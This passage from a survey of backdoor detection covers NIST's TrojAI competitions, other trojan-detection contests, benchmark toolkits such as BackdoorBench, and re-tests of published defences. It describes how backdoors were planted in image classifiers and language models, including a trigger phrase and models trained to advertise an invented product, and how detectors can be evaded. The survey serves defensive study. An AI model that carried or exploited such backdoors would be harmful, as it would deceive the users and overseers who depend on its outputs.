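A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates from the two outputs. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually accurate. The defender repeats this and takes the median prediction. The number of queries needed doesn't grow with the number of values in each input, but the amount of data needed to train a new linear model does.

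The method loses precision. For a model with 100 input values, the basic version guarantees predictions within 1 unit of the clean answer only if the original model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

For some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the defender can build a complete clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, and any sufficiently accurate model would give the same list. The defender then estimates the weight of each combination from trusted samples, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

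These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the attacker, but the defender has to confirm that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of random samples. The simpler remedy of averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood of that input, and such corruption barely affects the model's overall accuracy.

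The main assumption is that the true labels follow a pattern such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. It is unknown whether the labels of road-sign pictures follow any such pattern. The method must also take much less computation than training a new model, since a buyer who could train one would not need the suspect model.

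## Competitions on models the detectors have never seen

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own detectors on models they had trained. They could examine every model, choose the attacks and adjust the detector until it worked. A sequestered test prevents this because someone else runs the detector on models its designers never see. TrojAI held 24 rounds of these tests between 2020 and 2024, and the US standards institute NIST administered them.

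### How TrojAI built its tests

A typical round had five steps:

1. The testers trained many models for one task, such as recognising traffic signs, and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They kept a model only if it did its ordinary task well and, if it had a backdoor, only if the trigger worked reliably.
3. They divided these models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set.
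4. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs. NIST ran the container on the test models, on a machine without a network connection.
5. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and the team could submit a new version about 12 hours later.

Reese and colleagues decided against sending the test models to the teams, although that would have been easier for everyone, because a team could then have studied each model by hand. The programme's goal was to develop detectors that work without human help.

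The testers made 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. A language-model round in April 2024 had 12 for training, 12 for testing and no holdout set. The testers reduced the training sets partly to encourage detectors that need few examples.

A badly trained model that often confuses two signs can look much like a backdoored one, so the testers aimed for high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial examples. In the traffic-sign rounds, they also put trigger shapes on some signs that the backdoor was not meant to affect and left those labels correct. The shape alone therefore did not predict the target, and the model had to learn to link the target to a particular shape on a particular sign.

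Planting a backdoor can also leave clues that a real attacker might avoid. In the April 2024 round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models had seen it so often in training that they completed the phrase when given "mercury", which made the backdoors very easy to detect. The testers later trained language models to change the meaning of an answer instead, for example by answering a question correctly and then advertising an invented product. In the last language-model detection round, in October 2024, the submitted detectors had ROC-AUCs below 0.6.

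### Two ways to score a detector

A TrojAI detector gives each model a probability p that it contains a backdoor. The programme first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which is

- −ln p for a backdoored model
- −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

averaged over all models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was half of that.

The ROC-AUC uses only the order of the answers. Suppose two detectors examine the same six models:

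| Model | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Backdoored | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Backdoored | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| **Cross-entropy** | 0.44 | 1.89 |
| **ROC-AUC** | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A backdoored model can be paired with a clean one in nine ways. Both detectors give the backdoored model the higher score in eight of these pairs, so both have a ROC-AUC of 8/9. But detector B gives every clean model a probability close to 1 of having a backdoor, and its cross-entropy is far worse than guessing would give.

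Cross-entropy rises sharply when a detector is confidently wrong. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored produces a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. Teams therefore learned to cap their probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting confidence levels. In round 12, one team submitted a detector that gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another detector from the same team separated clean from backdoored models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

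TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main score, which leaves the buyer of a detector to set the alarm threshold. In the earlier example, Detector B would flag all 10,000 of the company's models unless someone had enough clean models to recalibrate it.

### Detectors that fitted one round

The three sets let the testers measure overfitting, where a detector learns the peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In round 4, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and was the team's first to reach the target.

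A team could also overfit to the test set without seeing it, by keeping whatever changes improved its leaderboard score. The holdout set guarded against this because teams got no feedback from it during a round. In the submissions that Reese and colleagues examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so such overfitting does not seem to have happened.

Good results in one round often did not carry over to the next, even when the task was the same. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all used artificial pictures of traffic signs, and the testers ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two. No detector submitted to round 3 did well on round 4. However, the most successful team's detectors became more general, and some of its round 4 submissions also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

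The testers looked for properties of a model that predicted mistakes by the better detectors in each round. Familiar architectures and datasets usually made little difference. The number of training epochs (passes through the data), the learning rate and the batch size (how many examples the model sees per step) often had a significant effect. The trigger mattered too. In round 4, for instance, models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one. In an October 2024 round on agents acting in a simulated environment, detectors correctly classified 95% of the shallower networks but only 84% of the deeper ones.

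Several settings often changed at once, so these comparisons cannot always identify the cause. But they are consistent with controlled experiments by Yan and colleagues, who made backdoors harder to detect by changing only the training intensity.

### Combining detectors from different teams

Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different models. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

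Reese and colleagues tried two methods on the first nine rounds. One was LASSO, which adds up the detectors' answers with a weight for each and sets many of the weights to zero. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), which in this case used all the eligible detectors. Both learned from the answers on the test set, and the testers then tried them on the holdout set. These are the holdout cross-entropies:

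| Round and task | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, traffic signs | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, traffic signs | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, traffic signs | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, traffic signs | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
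| 8, question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, mixed text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

On the holdout set, at least one of the two combinations beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, sometimes by a wide margin. In the other four, both lost to it, and in rounds 2 and 8 one of them did worse than guessing. On the test set, where the combinations had learned their weights, one of them came first in every round, so test results alone would have made combining detectors look like a reliable improvement.

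The failures probably occurred because the detectors were too similar. Many were slightly different versions from the same team, and the average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and set. A further analysis of rounds 3 and 6 supports this explanation. Random forests, which average the outputs of many small decision trees, did worse when they used only one team's detectors than when they used detectors from several teams.

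### Clean models that look backdoored

In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. In round 5, 36 of 252 clean models did so. The testers treated these models as candidates for natural backdoors, because a false alarm shared by competing teams' detectors may mean that the model itself is unusual.

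The candidates had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings did not fool the detectors. A model can also fool detectors because it differs from the detectors' training examples, even if it has no weakness an attacker could use.

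In round 11, another traffic-sign round, the testers therefore looked for such weaknesses directly by searching each model for a patch that would make it misclassify signs consistently. Patches that covered at least half of a sign usually worked well on clean and backdoored models alike, so finding one is poor evidence of tampering. Patches that covered 5% to 15% of a sign, like the real triggers, were the most informative. After the testers excluded patches that matched a planted backdoor, no small patch had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

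Reese and colleagues concluded that natural backdoors had not distorted the scores. That seems right for round 11, but only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate. The result is weak evidence about round 5, where 14% of the clean models were candidates.

They also proposed a way to measure natural backdoors that involves no patches. Their example is a model that classifies satellite pictures and has learned to associate sports fields with schools. The owner of a military base could exploit this by building a football pitch there. More generally, take pictures of a single class y and an attribute that should not affect the answer. The weakness is the change in the error rate when the attribute changes from b to a:

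P[error | attribute = a, class = y] − P[error | attribute = b, class = y]

Dividing the difference in error rates by its standard error prevents a few chance errors from producing a high score. The testers applied the measure to a classifier for about 60 kinds of site. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. This is far too large to be chance, even though the testers had searched many time windows for the largest difference. However, the method assumes that attributes are independent. If the 8 o'clock pictures came mostly from certain countries, the model might be responding to the landscape and not the time of day.

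### Backdoors too weak to enter the test

The thresholds in step 2 kept weak backdoors out of the tests. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both ordinary and triggered questions. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected answer, which for a triggered question is the answer the attacker chose. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger needed an ASR above 95%.

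Such thresholds are reasonable because the effect of a trigger that rarely works is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors, and a detector that clears the model may not be making a serious mistake. But a weak backdoor is enough for some attackers. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It may also need fewer poisoned examples than a more reliable trigger.

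The testers had kept the models they rejected, so they could check whether detectors developed for strong backdoors also found weaker ones. For question answering, they selected rejected models that were good at ordinary questions but scored below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none above 0.6. They then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 and measured how well it separated these models from the clean models in the original test.

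The detectors did almost as well when the backdoor worked only occasionally, so whatever they were detecting was still present. Half of them lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC, and the best ones did not lose noticeably more than the others.

For the language-model round, the testers found 12 rejected models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. Scanning these models took longer, so they ran only each team's best detector. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test models. On the weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

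With so few models, the exact scores are not very reliable, but a drop from perfect separation to guessing is too large to ignore. It is also worrying because "low ASR" (attack success rate) meant anything below 95%, so some of these backdoors may still have worked most of the time. The detectors may have depended on how thoroughly the original models had memorised their triggers, a clue that a weaker backdoor might not leave. The study did not test this. Doing so would be worthwhile because it would show whether the perfect scores reflected a general ability to detect backdoors or a side effect of how the testers planted them.

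A benchmark's admission thresholds limit what its results can show. The perfect scores from April 2024 apply only to backdoors that work more than 95% of the time, and the test did not show that detection could collapse below that level. A better benchmark would include backdoors of many strengths and report the detection rate for each, so that buyers could see where a detector stops working.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) made public 28,235 leftover models, more than the testers used in all the rounds together. Some were extras, and others had missed a threshold. NIST warns that they may be poorly trained, so anyone who uses them would first have to select the ones that still do their ordinary task well.

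### What other contests asked for

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a contest of the European Space Agency, compares it with three earlier ones:

| Contest | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2022 | Image classifiers | Plant, detect and analyse backdoors |
| Trojan Removal Competition, ICLR 2023 | Image classifiers | Repair backdoored models |
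| Trojan Detection Challenge, NeurIPS 2023 | Language models | Find the triggers |
| Trojan Horse Hunt, SaTML 2025 | Models that forecast time series | Find the triggers |

The 2022 challenge was the closest to TrojAI, but its backdoors were designed to evade detection. At most 18 teams entered the detection track, so the best entry came from a small field. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) later used models from both programmes to test a simple detector that uses only the weights. The detector first sorts the weights, because the order of a network's units is arbitrary, and then learns a weighted sum that separates clean from backdoored models. This method suits a contest, where the organisers supply many labelled models made in the same way, but a carmaker with one purchased model has no comparable set to train the detector on.

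The 2023 challenge put 1,000 triggers into a single language model. Entrants received the target texts and had to work out which phrases produced them. The organisers measured recall, which is how closely the recovered phrases matched the real triggers, and also how often the recovered phrases produced the target. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one entrant's results and those of three standard methods:

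| Method | Recall | Target produced |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the triggers | 0.14 | not measured |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 5.6% |
| UAT | 0.131 | 3.0% |
| GCG, the entrant's best run | 0.167 | 98.7% |

The entrant could force the target text almost every time, but the entrant's guesses at the trigger were barely better than random sentences. A language model has so many possible inputs that a search can find some phrase to produce almost any text, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. A phrase that forces a suspicious answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Another report from the contest, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), also found that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than forcing the targets. It suggests the organisers may have made the task easier than it could be, since triggers can in theory be made infeasible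 to find.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether people could recognise a backdoor's trigger. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an image classifier with 16 backdoors, of which entrants knew 12. The triggers were patches, styles such as a wood-grain texture, or natural features such as a fork in the picture. Entrants produced images meant to show each known trigger, and 100 people tried to pick the right description from a list of eight. For the four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), entrants could use any method.

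Reese and colleagues report detailed results for FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average on the known triggers. It reconstructs a rough trigger, describes it in words and has an image generator draw a clearer version. On average, 59% of people recognised the patches and 63% the natural features, but only 12.5% recognised the styles, the same as guessing.

Strong backdoors were not always easy to recognise. Only 5% of people identified the elephant-skin style, which had an ASR of 100%, while 88% identified the sandwich trigger, which worked on 37% of pictures. Sandwiches are easy to draw and name, so the type of trigger mattered more here than its strength.

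### An attacker who can respond

Testing on hidden models prevents a team from tuning its detector to the test, but it doesn't show whether the detector can catch a backdoor tuned to evade it, because the backdoors are fixed before the detectors arrive. TrojAI's testers made later rounds harder and added new kinds of trigger, such as colour filters over the whole picture, but a real attacker could study one particular detector and keep trying until a backdoor got past it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the designer fixed the detector's rule before building new test backdoors, yet the detector failed once an attacker trained against its statistic.

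Publishing a hidden test set also ends its use as a hidden test for new detectors. The public catalogue for NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* now includes the holdout set from round 10, which has 144 models, half of them backdoored. Researchers can use it to compare methods.

The containers could be more useful than the old models. TrojAI stored finished detectors in containers that NIST could run again, so testers could try them on weak backdoors long after submission. The same system could support a two-stage contest. Detector teams would submit a container with a fixed alarm threshold, and attacking teams would then train models to evade it, with a limited number of attempts and a required ASR and clean accuracy. NIST would run the detector on those models and on new clean ones. This would be expensive, but it would measure both how well a detector resists an informed attacker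 and how often it raises false alarms at the same threshold.

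## Shared toolkits and the re-testing of published defences

Outside contests such as TrojAI, no organiser sets common test conditions, so two papers may report different results for the same defence because one used a fainter trigger, a deeper network or a longer training run. Open toolkits are meant to remove such differences by giving everyone the same code for attacks, defences and measurements.

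### What a toolkit standardises

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit of 20 attacks and 32 defences, mainly for image classifiers. The user chooses a dataset, an architecture, an attack and a poisoning rate. One module produces the poisoned data or the backdoored model, a second applies a defence, and a third computes the results. A website lists the results and lets anyone download the models behind them, so researchers can test a new defence on the same models used to test older ones.

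| Part of the test | What the toolkit provides | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Working code with default settings | Which attacks are realistic, and whether to design one against the defence |
| Defences | Working code with default settings | How to tune them, and how many clean samples to allow |
| Data and training | The same datasets, architectures and training recipe for everyone | Whether these resemble the intended use |
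| Metrics | The same formulas | How much lost accuracy is acceptable |

Wu and colleagues understandably left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings, so the collection favours methods that are easy to run. It also provides little evidence about model scanning, which only Neural Cleanse and one other of the 32 defences perform. Most of the rest look for poisoned examples or triggered inputs, or try to repair the model.

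For repairs, the toolkit combines the change in attack success rate (ASR) and the change in clean accuracy into one score:

(max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

On this combined score, a defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90% gets 0.94. But a defence that lowers the ASR from 95% to 0% while reducing a ten-class model's accuracy from 92% to 10%, which is no better than chance, still gets 0.565. The score is therefore meaningful only when the ASR and accuracy are reported with it.

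### The BackdoorBench results

The published comparisons cover 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four architectures. That makes 15,360 possible combinations, of which Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Part of the gap is probably because some defences need batch normalisation layers, which two of the architectures lack.

The code has grown faster than the results. The first version had 8 attacks and 9 defences. Wu and colleagues had expanded it to 16 attacks and 27 defences by January 2024, and to 20 attacks and 32 defences by July, but the number of comparisons stayed at 11,492. The study therefore has results for only 192 of the 640 possible attack and defence pairs.

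At a 5% poisoning rate on a small network, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. The *BadNets* patch was easy to remove, but the equally old blended pattern withstood most defences on all four datasets. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the other three datasets.

The poisoning rate could reverse a defence's result. ABL, for example, sets aside the 500 training examples that the model learns fastest, on the assumption that they are poisoned. Against a clean-label attack, all 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. The assumption also failed in some runs with *BadNets*, where the network learned poisoned examples more slowly than clean ones, perhaps because the random changes that training makes to each picture disrupt a small patch. This matters for any defence that sorts pictures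 by learning speed, including the one that splits the data into a clean and a suspect pool.

### Toolkits for text, audio and language models

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images, text and audio. The toolkit has 11 datasets, seven defences and 17 attacks (eight for images, five for text and four for audio). It can also add noise and wrong labels, since real datasets contain both. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 pictures, film reviews and spoken commands, with a poisoning rate of 10%.

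The attacks carried over easily, but the defences did not. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR above 80%, and at least 95% on text. Neural Cleanse ran only on images because it requires inputs of a fixed size. Yu and colleagues describe four other defences as promising across the experiments: activation clustering, STRIP, fine-tuning on clean data, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then retrains the model. Their detailed results support this only for fine-tuning, and not in every case. In the runs without added noise or wrong labels, fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 9% or less on images but left it between 18% and 50% on text. With noise added to the images, WaNet still had an ASR of 63% after fine-tuning.

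Fine-pruning ruined the text models' accuracy, which was either 50.92% or 49.08% in all 12 runs. These figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if each model always gave the same one of the two possible answers. The ASR was 100% in ten runs and 0% in the other two, presumably depending on whether that answer was the target. In a ranking by ASR alone, the two runs at 0% would count as perfect defences.

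On film reviews with a *BadNets*-style trigger, activation clustering caught 46% of the poisoned examples, but its scores imply that only about 9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking reviews at random. Its results on images were also no better than random selection. STRIP caught 99% of the poisoned reviews but was only 60% accurate, while a detector that flagged nothing would have been 90% accurate. STRIP's accuracy implies that it also flagged about 44% of the clean reviews.

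This also casts doubt on the finding that wrong labels in the data significantly improve detection accuracy. For activation clustering on images with a *BadNets* patch, wrong labels raised accuracy from 54% to 64%. But the method did no better than chance in either case, and its accuracy rose because it flagged fewer examples.

A toolkit also standardises only the tests that people run with it. On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-18 models in BackdoorMBTI were about 77% accurate, while a similar network in BackdoorBench reached 94%. Because how thoroughly a model is trained affects how easy a backdoor is to detect, results from the two toolkits are not directly comparable.

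For language models that generate text, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard way to run and assess backdoor attacks. According to Reese and colleagues, it covers poisoned training data, altered weights, interference with the model's internal states, and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning. Childress and colleagues report that it does not cover backdoors in a model's architecture. The benchmark showed that backdoors work across a range of models and gave some indication that larger models are more vulnerable to certain kinds.

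### What 183 papers reported

Toolkits make fair comparisons possible, but researchers don't have to use them. Abad and colleagues reviewed papers, mostly from nine leading AI and security conferences, and recorded how designers had tested their published defences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Released code | about 80% |
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
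| Tested on ImageNet | about 20% |
| Reported clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Reported running time | about 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | 9 of 183 papers |

The figure for clean accuracy is the most worrying, since a defence can remove any backdoor by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues say in their conclusion that the 73% of papers used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they also found that most defences were tested on three datasets, so the weaker statement in the table is more likely to be right.

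Stealth matters because a trigger can be hidden from one kind of detector and obvious to another. WaNet's warp, for example, is hard to see in an image but stands out in the model's internal representations. Testing a defence on five attacks that all stand out in the same place therefore shows little more than testing it on one. Variety was also limited in time, since the newest of the five attacks that papers used most often dates from 2021.

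### Re-testing the defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves and compared 13 of them mainly by the ASR and accuracy that remained after the defence. They used five attacks (BadNets, blended patterns, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus), four architectures and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and also tested 0% to see how each defence affects a clean model. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing.

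The table gives average percentages for five of the defences. NAD and I-BAU retrain a finished model, while Metasift picks out clean data before training begins. Without any attack or defence, the four architectures averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR at 0.5% poisoning | CIFAR-100: ASR at 20% | CIFAR-100: accuracy with no attack | ImageNet: ASR at 0.5% | ImageNet: accuracy with no attack |
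|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41 | 95 | 69 | 84 | 0.1 |
| BaDExpert | 67 | 99 | 82 | 58 | 79 |
| NAD | 32 | 25 | 68 | 43 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 25 | 26 | 40 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Metasift | 8 | 68 | 13 | 0.1 | 71 |

Only Metasift worked on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy high and the ASR at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate. But on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, it left a clean model with 13% accuracy, so no defence in the study did well on both.

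Some of the attack success rates (ASRs) come from models that no longer function. Another defence, Reback, had an ASR of 62.5% on ImageNet when there was no attack. The model's accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model gets on 1,000 classes by always predicting the same one. If that class is the attacker's target, the ASR is 100%, as with the pruned text models. The average would be 62.5% if this happened in five of eight runs and the ASR was 0% in the other three.

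The results for spectral signatures look like a simple failure, but part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a dataset has C classes of equal size, and an attacker relabels a share r of all the pictures as one target class. The poisoned share of that class is then about

rC / (1 + rC)

At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned pictures make up 9% of the target class in a dataset with ten classes, 50% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. The spectral signatures defence relies on poisoned pictures being a minority of their class. At a 20% rate on CIFAR-100, they make up 95% of it, so the outliers that the defence removes are more likely to be clean. This is still a real failure, because a defender who doesn't know the rate would be misled. But the same poisoning rate can mean a very different attack on each dataset. This may be one reason why defences in BackdoorBench did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where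 a 5% rate would make the target class 91% poisoned, compared with 33% on CIFAR-10.

The BaDExpert results are harder to explain. The BaDExpert paper reported an average ASR of 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and almost perfect detection on ImageNet, so dataset size is not an obvious reason for the failure. BaDExpert rejects suspicious images and leaves the original model unchanged, so its ASR depends on how the tester counts rejected images. A difference in counting or default settings chosen for another dataset could explain the gap, but finding out would require comparing the two sets of code.

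The defences' effect at low poisoning rates is also unclear, because Abad and colleagues give the undefended ASR only as an average over all rates. On CIFAR-100, the blended pattern's undefended ASR averaged about 50% on two of the architectures, so the attack may already have been weak at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. An ASR of 41% after a defence could therefore be a large improvement or none.

The researchers also repeated one *BadNets* test ten times. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Comparing two defences on a single run can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

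### A consistency score and what it misses

To measure whether a defence works equally well on different datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score. For one experiment on n datasets, it is

(1/n) Σ |ASRᵢ − average ASR|

where ASRᵢ is the attack success rate that remains on dataset i. The score for a defence is the average over all experiments, and lower means more consistent.

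If a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet, the average is 40%. The three rates are 30, 0 and 30 points from that average, so the score, which is the mean distance, is 20. A useless defence that leaves 98% on all three datasets gets a perfect score of 0, but a much better one that leaves 0%, 0% and 30% scores 13.3.

The score also ignores accuracy, which affected the results. The three defences with scores near zero were I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB. On ImageNet, I-BAU's accuracy was about 2% or less, Trap and Replace's was below 15%, and PDB produced no results. Abad and colleagues point out these failures. The score would be more useful if it were reported with the average ASR and clean accuracy, and if unfinished runs were counted as failures.

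### Limits of the re-test

Abad and colleagues tested only on images and ran every defence with its default settings. This treats the defences equally, but a careful user would tune them, so they acknowledge that they probably underestimated several. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on two of the three datasets, MNIST and ImageNet, even without a defence, so only three of the five attacks were effective there. None of the five was designed to defeat a particular defence.

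There is even less evidence on model scanning. The researchers ran three detectors, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, on ten backdoored models for each setting. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed Narcissus. The researchers describe tests only on backdoored models, so there is no false-alarm rate.

### Failures without an adaptive attacker

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three model scanners on triggers within the scanners' stated scope and varied ordinary details such as the dataset, the architecture or the length of training. This largely avoided the apparent unfairness of re-testing a detector on attacks it was never meant to catch.

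Neural Cleanse's original alarm rule cannot flag any model with two classes. Suppose it finds masks of 10 and 200 pixels. The median is 105, and both masks are 95 pixels away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 95. The anomaly index is 95/(1.4826 × 95), or 0.67. The 95s cancel out, so any two masks of different sizes give the same index, far below the threshold of 2. Yu and colleagues use film reviews with only two classes, positive and negative, so the rule could never flag a backdoor there. They nonetheless expect Neural Cleanse to do as well on other kinds of data as on images.

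Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four large architectures and two datasets, using a trigger patch that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in five. With one pair of models per combination, these counts are only a rough guide, but they are supported by the patches Neural Cleanse recovered, which in the deeper networks looked more like objects of the target class than like the trigger.

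The second scanner, ABS, looks for individual neurons that push a model towards one class. It could detect backdoors planted by poisoning half of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 11%, the backdoors still had an ASR above 99%, but ABS missed them, probably because their effect was spread over many neurons.

MNTD, the third, trains a classifier on thousands of small clean and backdoored models. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.50 when the clean test models trained for eight passes through the data instead of four. On 40 fully trained networks, it was 0.43. It dropped to 0.13 when the clean networks trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, which means MNTD usually gave clean networks higher scores than backdoored ones. The classifier had apparently learned to detect thorough training, which was correlated with backdoors in its training examples.

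Even when its ROC-AUC was high, MNTD was hard to use on a single model. With an alarm threshold taken from its training models, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. This didn't require a deliberate attack, and a carmaker could have caused the same problem just by training its sign classifier for longer.

### Keeping the tests current

Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. They also ask researchers to tune each defence with equal effort, repeat their runs, and report running time and the effect on clean models. The public list could save a lot of computing time, because designers of a new defence would not have to run the others again. If testing 13 defences took about 170 days of computing, adding one more to the same tests would take roughly 13 days.

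Testing a new attack takes more computing time because it has to be run against every defence. Testing one attack against 13 defences, with four architectures, three datasets and four poisoning rates, takes 624 runs. At the study's average of about an hour and a half per run, that is 38 days, or more than a year if each run is repeated ten times. The study used up the yearly allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, including preparation and failed runs.

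Public leaderboards also encourage people to tune their defences to the test, sometimes unintentionally. For example, if 20 equally good defences have results that vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best single result will be about 9 points too high just by luck.

Childress and colleagues suggest yearly rounds with new kinds of attack and a live scoreboard of which defences stop which attacks. Among the main difficulties with yearly rounds, they say, are the organisers' limited time and the need for rules that can change as attacks do. They also want benchmarks to include suspicious models from public repositories. One scanner flagged 57 such files, none of which resembled the models in existing contests. Including these files would make a benchmark more realistic, but they can't be used to measure how many backdoors a defence catches, because their backdoors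 are only suspected. Licences and privacy are further obstacles to including them.

Replacing all the attacks every year would make it impossible to tell whether defences had improved or the new attacks were easier. It would be sensible to keep a fixed set of attacks for comparison and add a smaller set that stays hidden until designers have submitted their defences. The organisers could also run older defences on each new set. A defence that does well on the fixed attacks but poorly on the new ones may have been tuned to the test, or the new attacks may simply be harder. If defences designed before the fixed set became public do as badly on the new attacks as those designed afterwards, difficulty is the more likely explanation. This comparison needs working code for the older defences, which about a fifth of the papers did not provide. To reduce computation, the organisers could run the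 full range of poisoning rates only on small datasets and use ImageNet for a few selected tests.

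## Moving detection from images to text and language models

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models grew larger, according to Reese and colleagues. But it began as a method for images, and text lacks much of what makes it work there.

### Why the search for a trigger gets stuck

Neural Cleanse can use gradients to search for a trigger because pixels, unlike words, can change slightly. In a language model, a program can smoothly adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, but most of the embeddings it could produce don't correspond to any token. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that searches of this kind usually fail to converge or end with invalid tokens.

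The alternative is to try real phrases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

100,000³ = 10^15

A program that tested 1,000 phrases a second would need about 32,000 years to try 10^15 candidate phrases. The number of candidates can't be the only obstacle, because a colour patch of only 16 pixels can take about 10^115 forms, and Neural Cleanse used gradients to recover a trigger of that size from a traffic-sign model. A search through text needs either a substitute for those gradients or a much shorter list of candidates.

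Searching for a trigger for every possible target is also harder in a model that writes text. A film-review classifier has only two labels to check, but an attacker can make a language model produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target sentence in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The defender would have to search for a trigger for each of about 3 × 10^31 possible sentences of that length.

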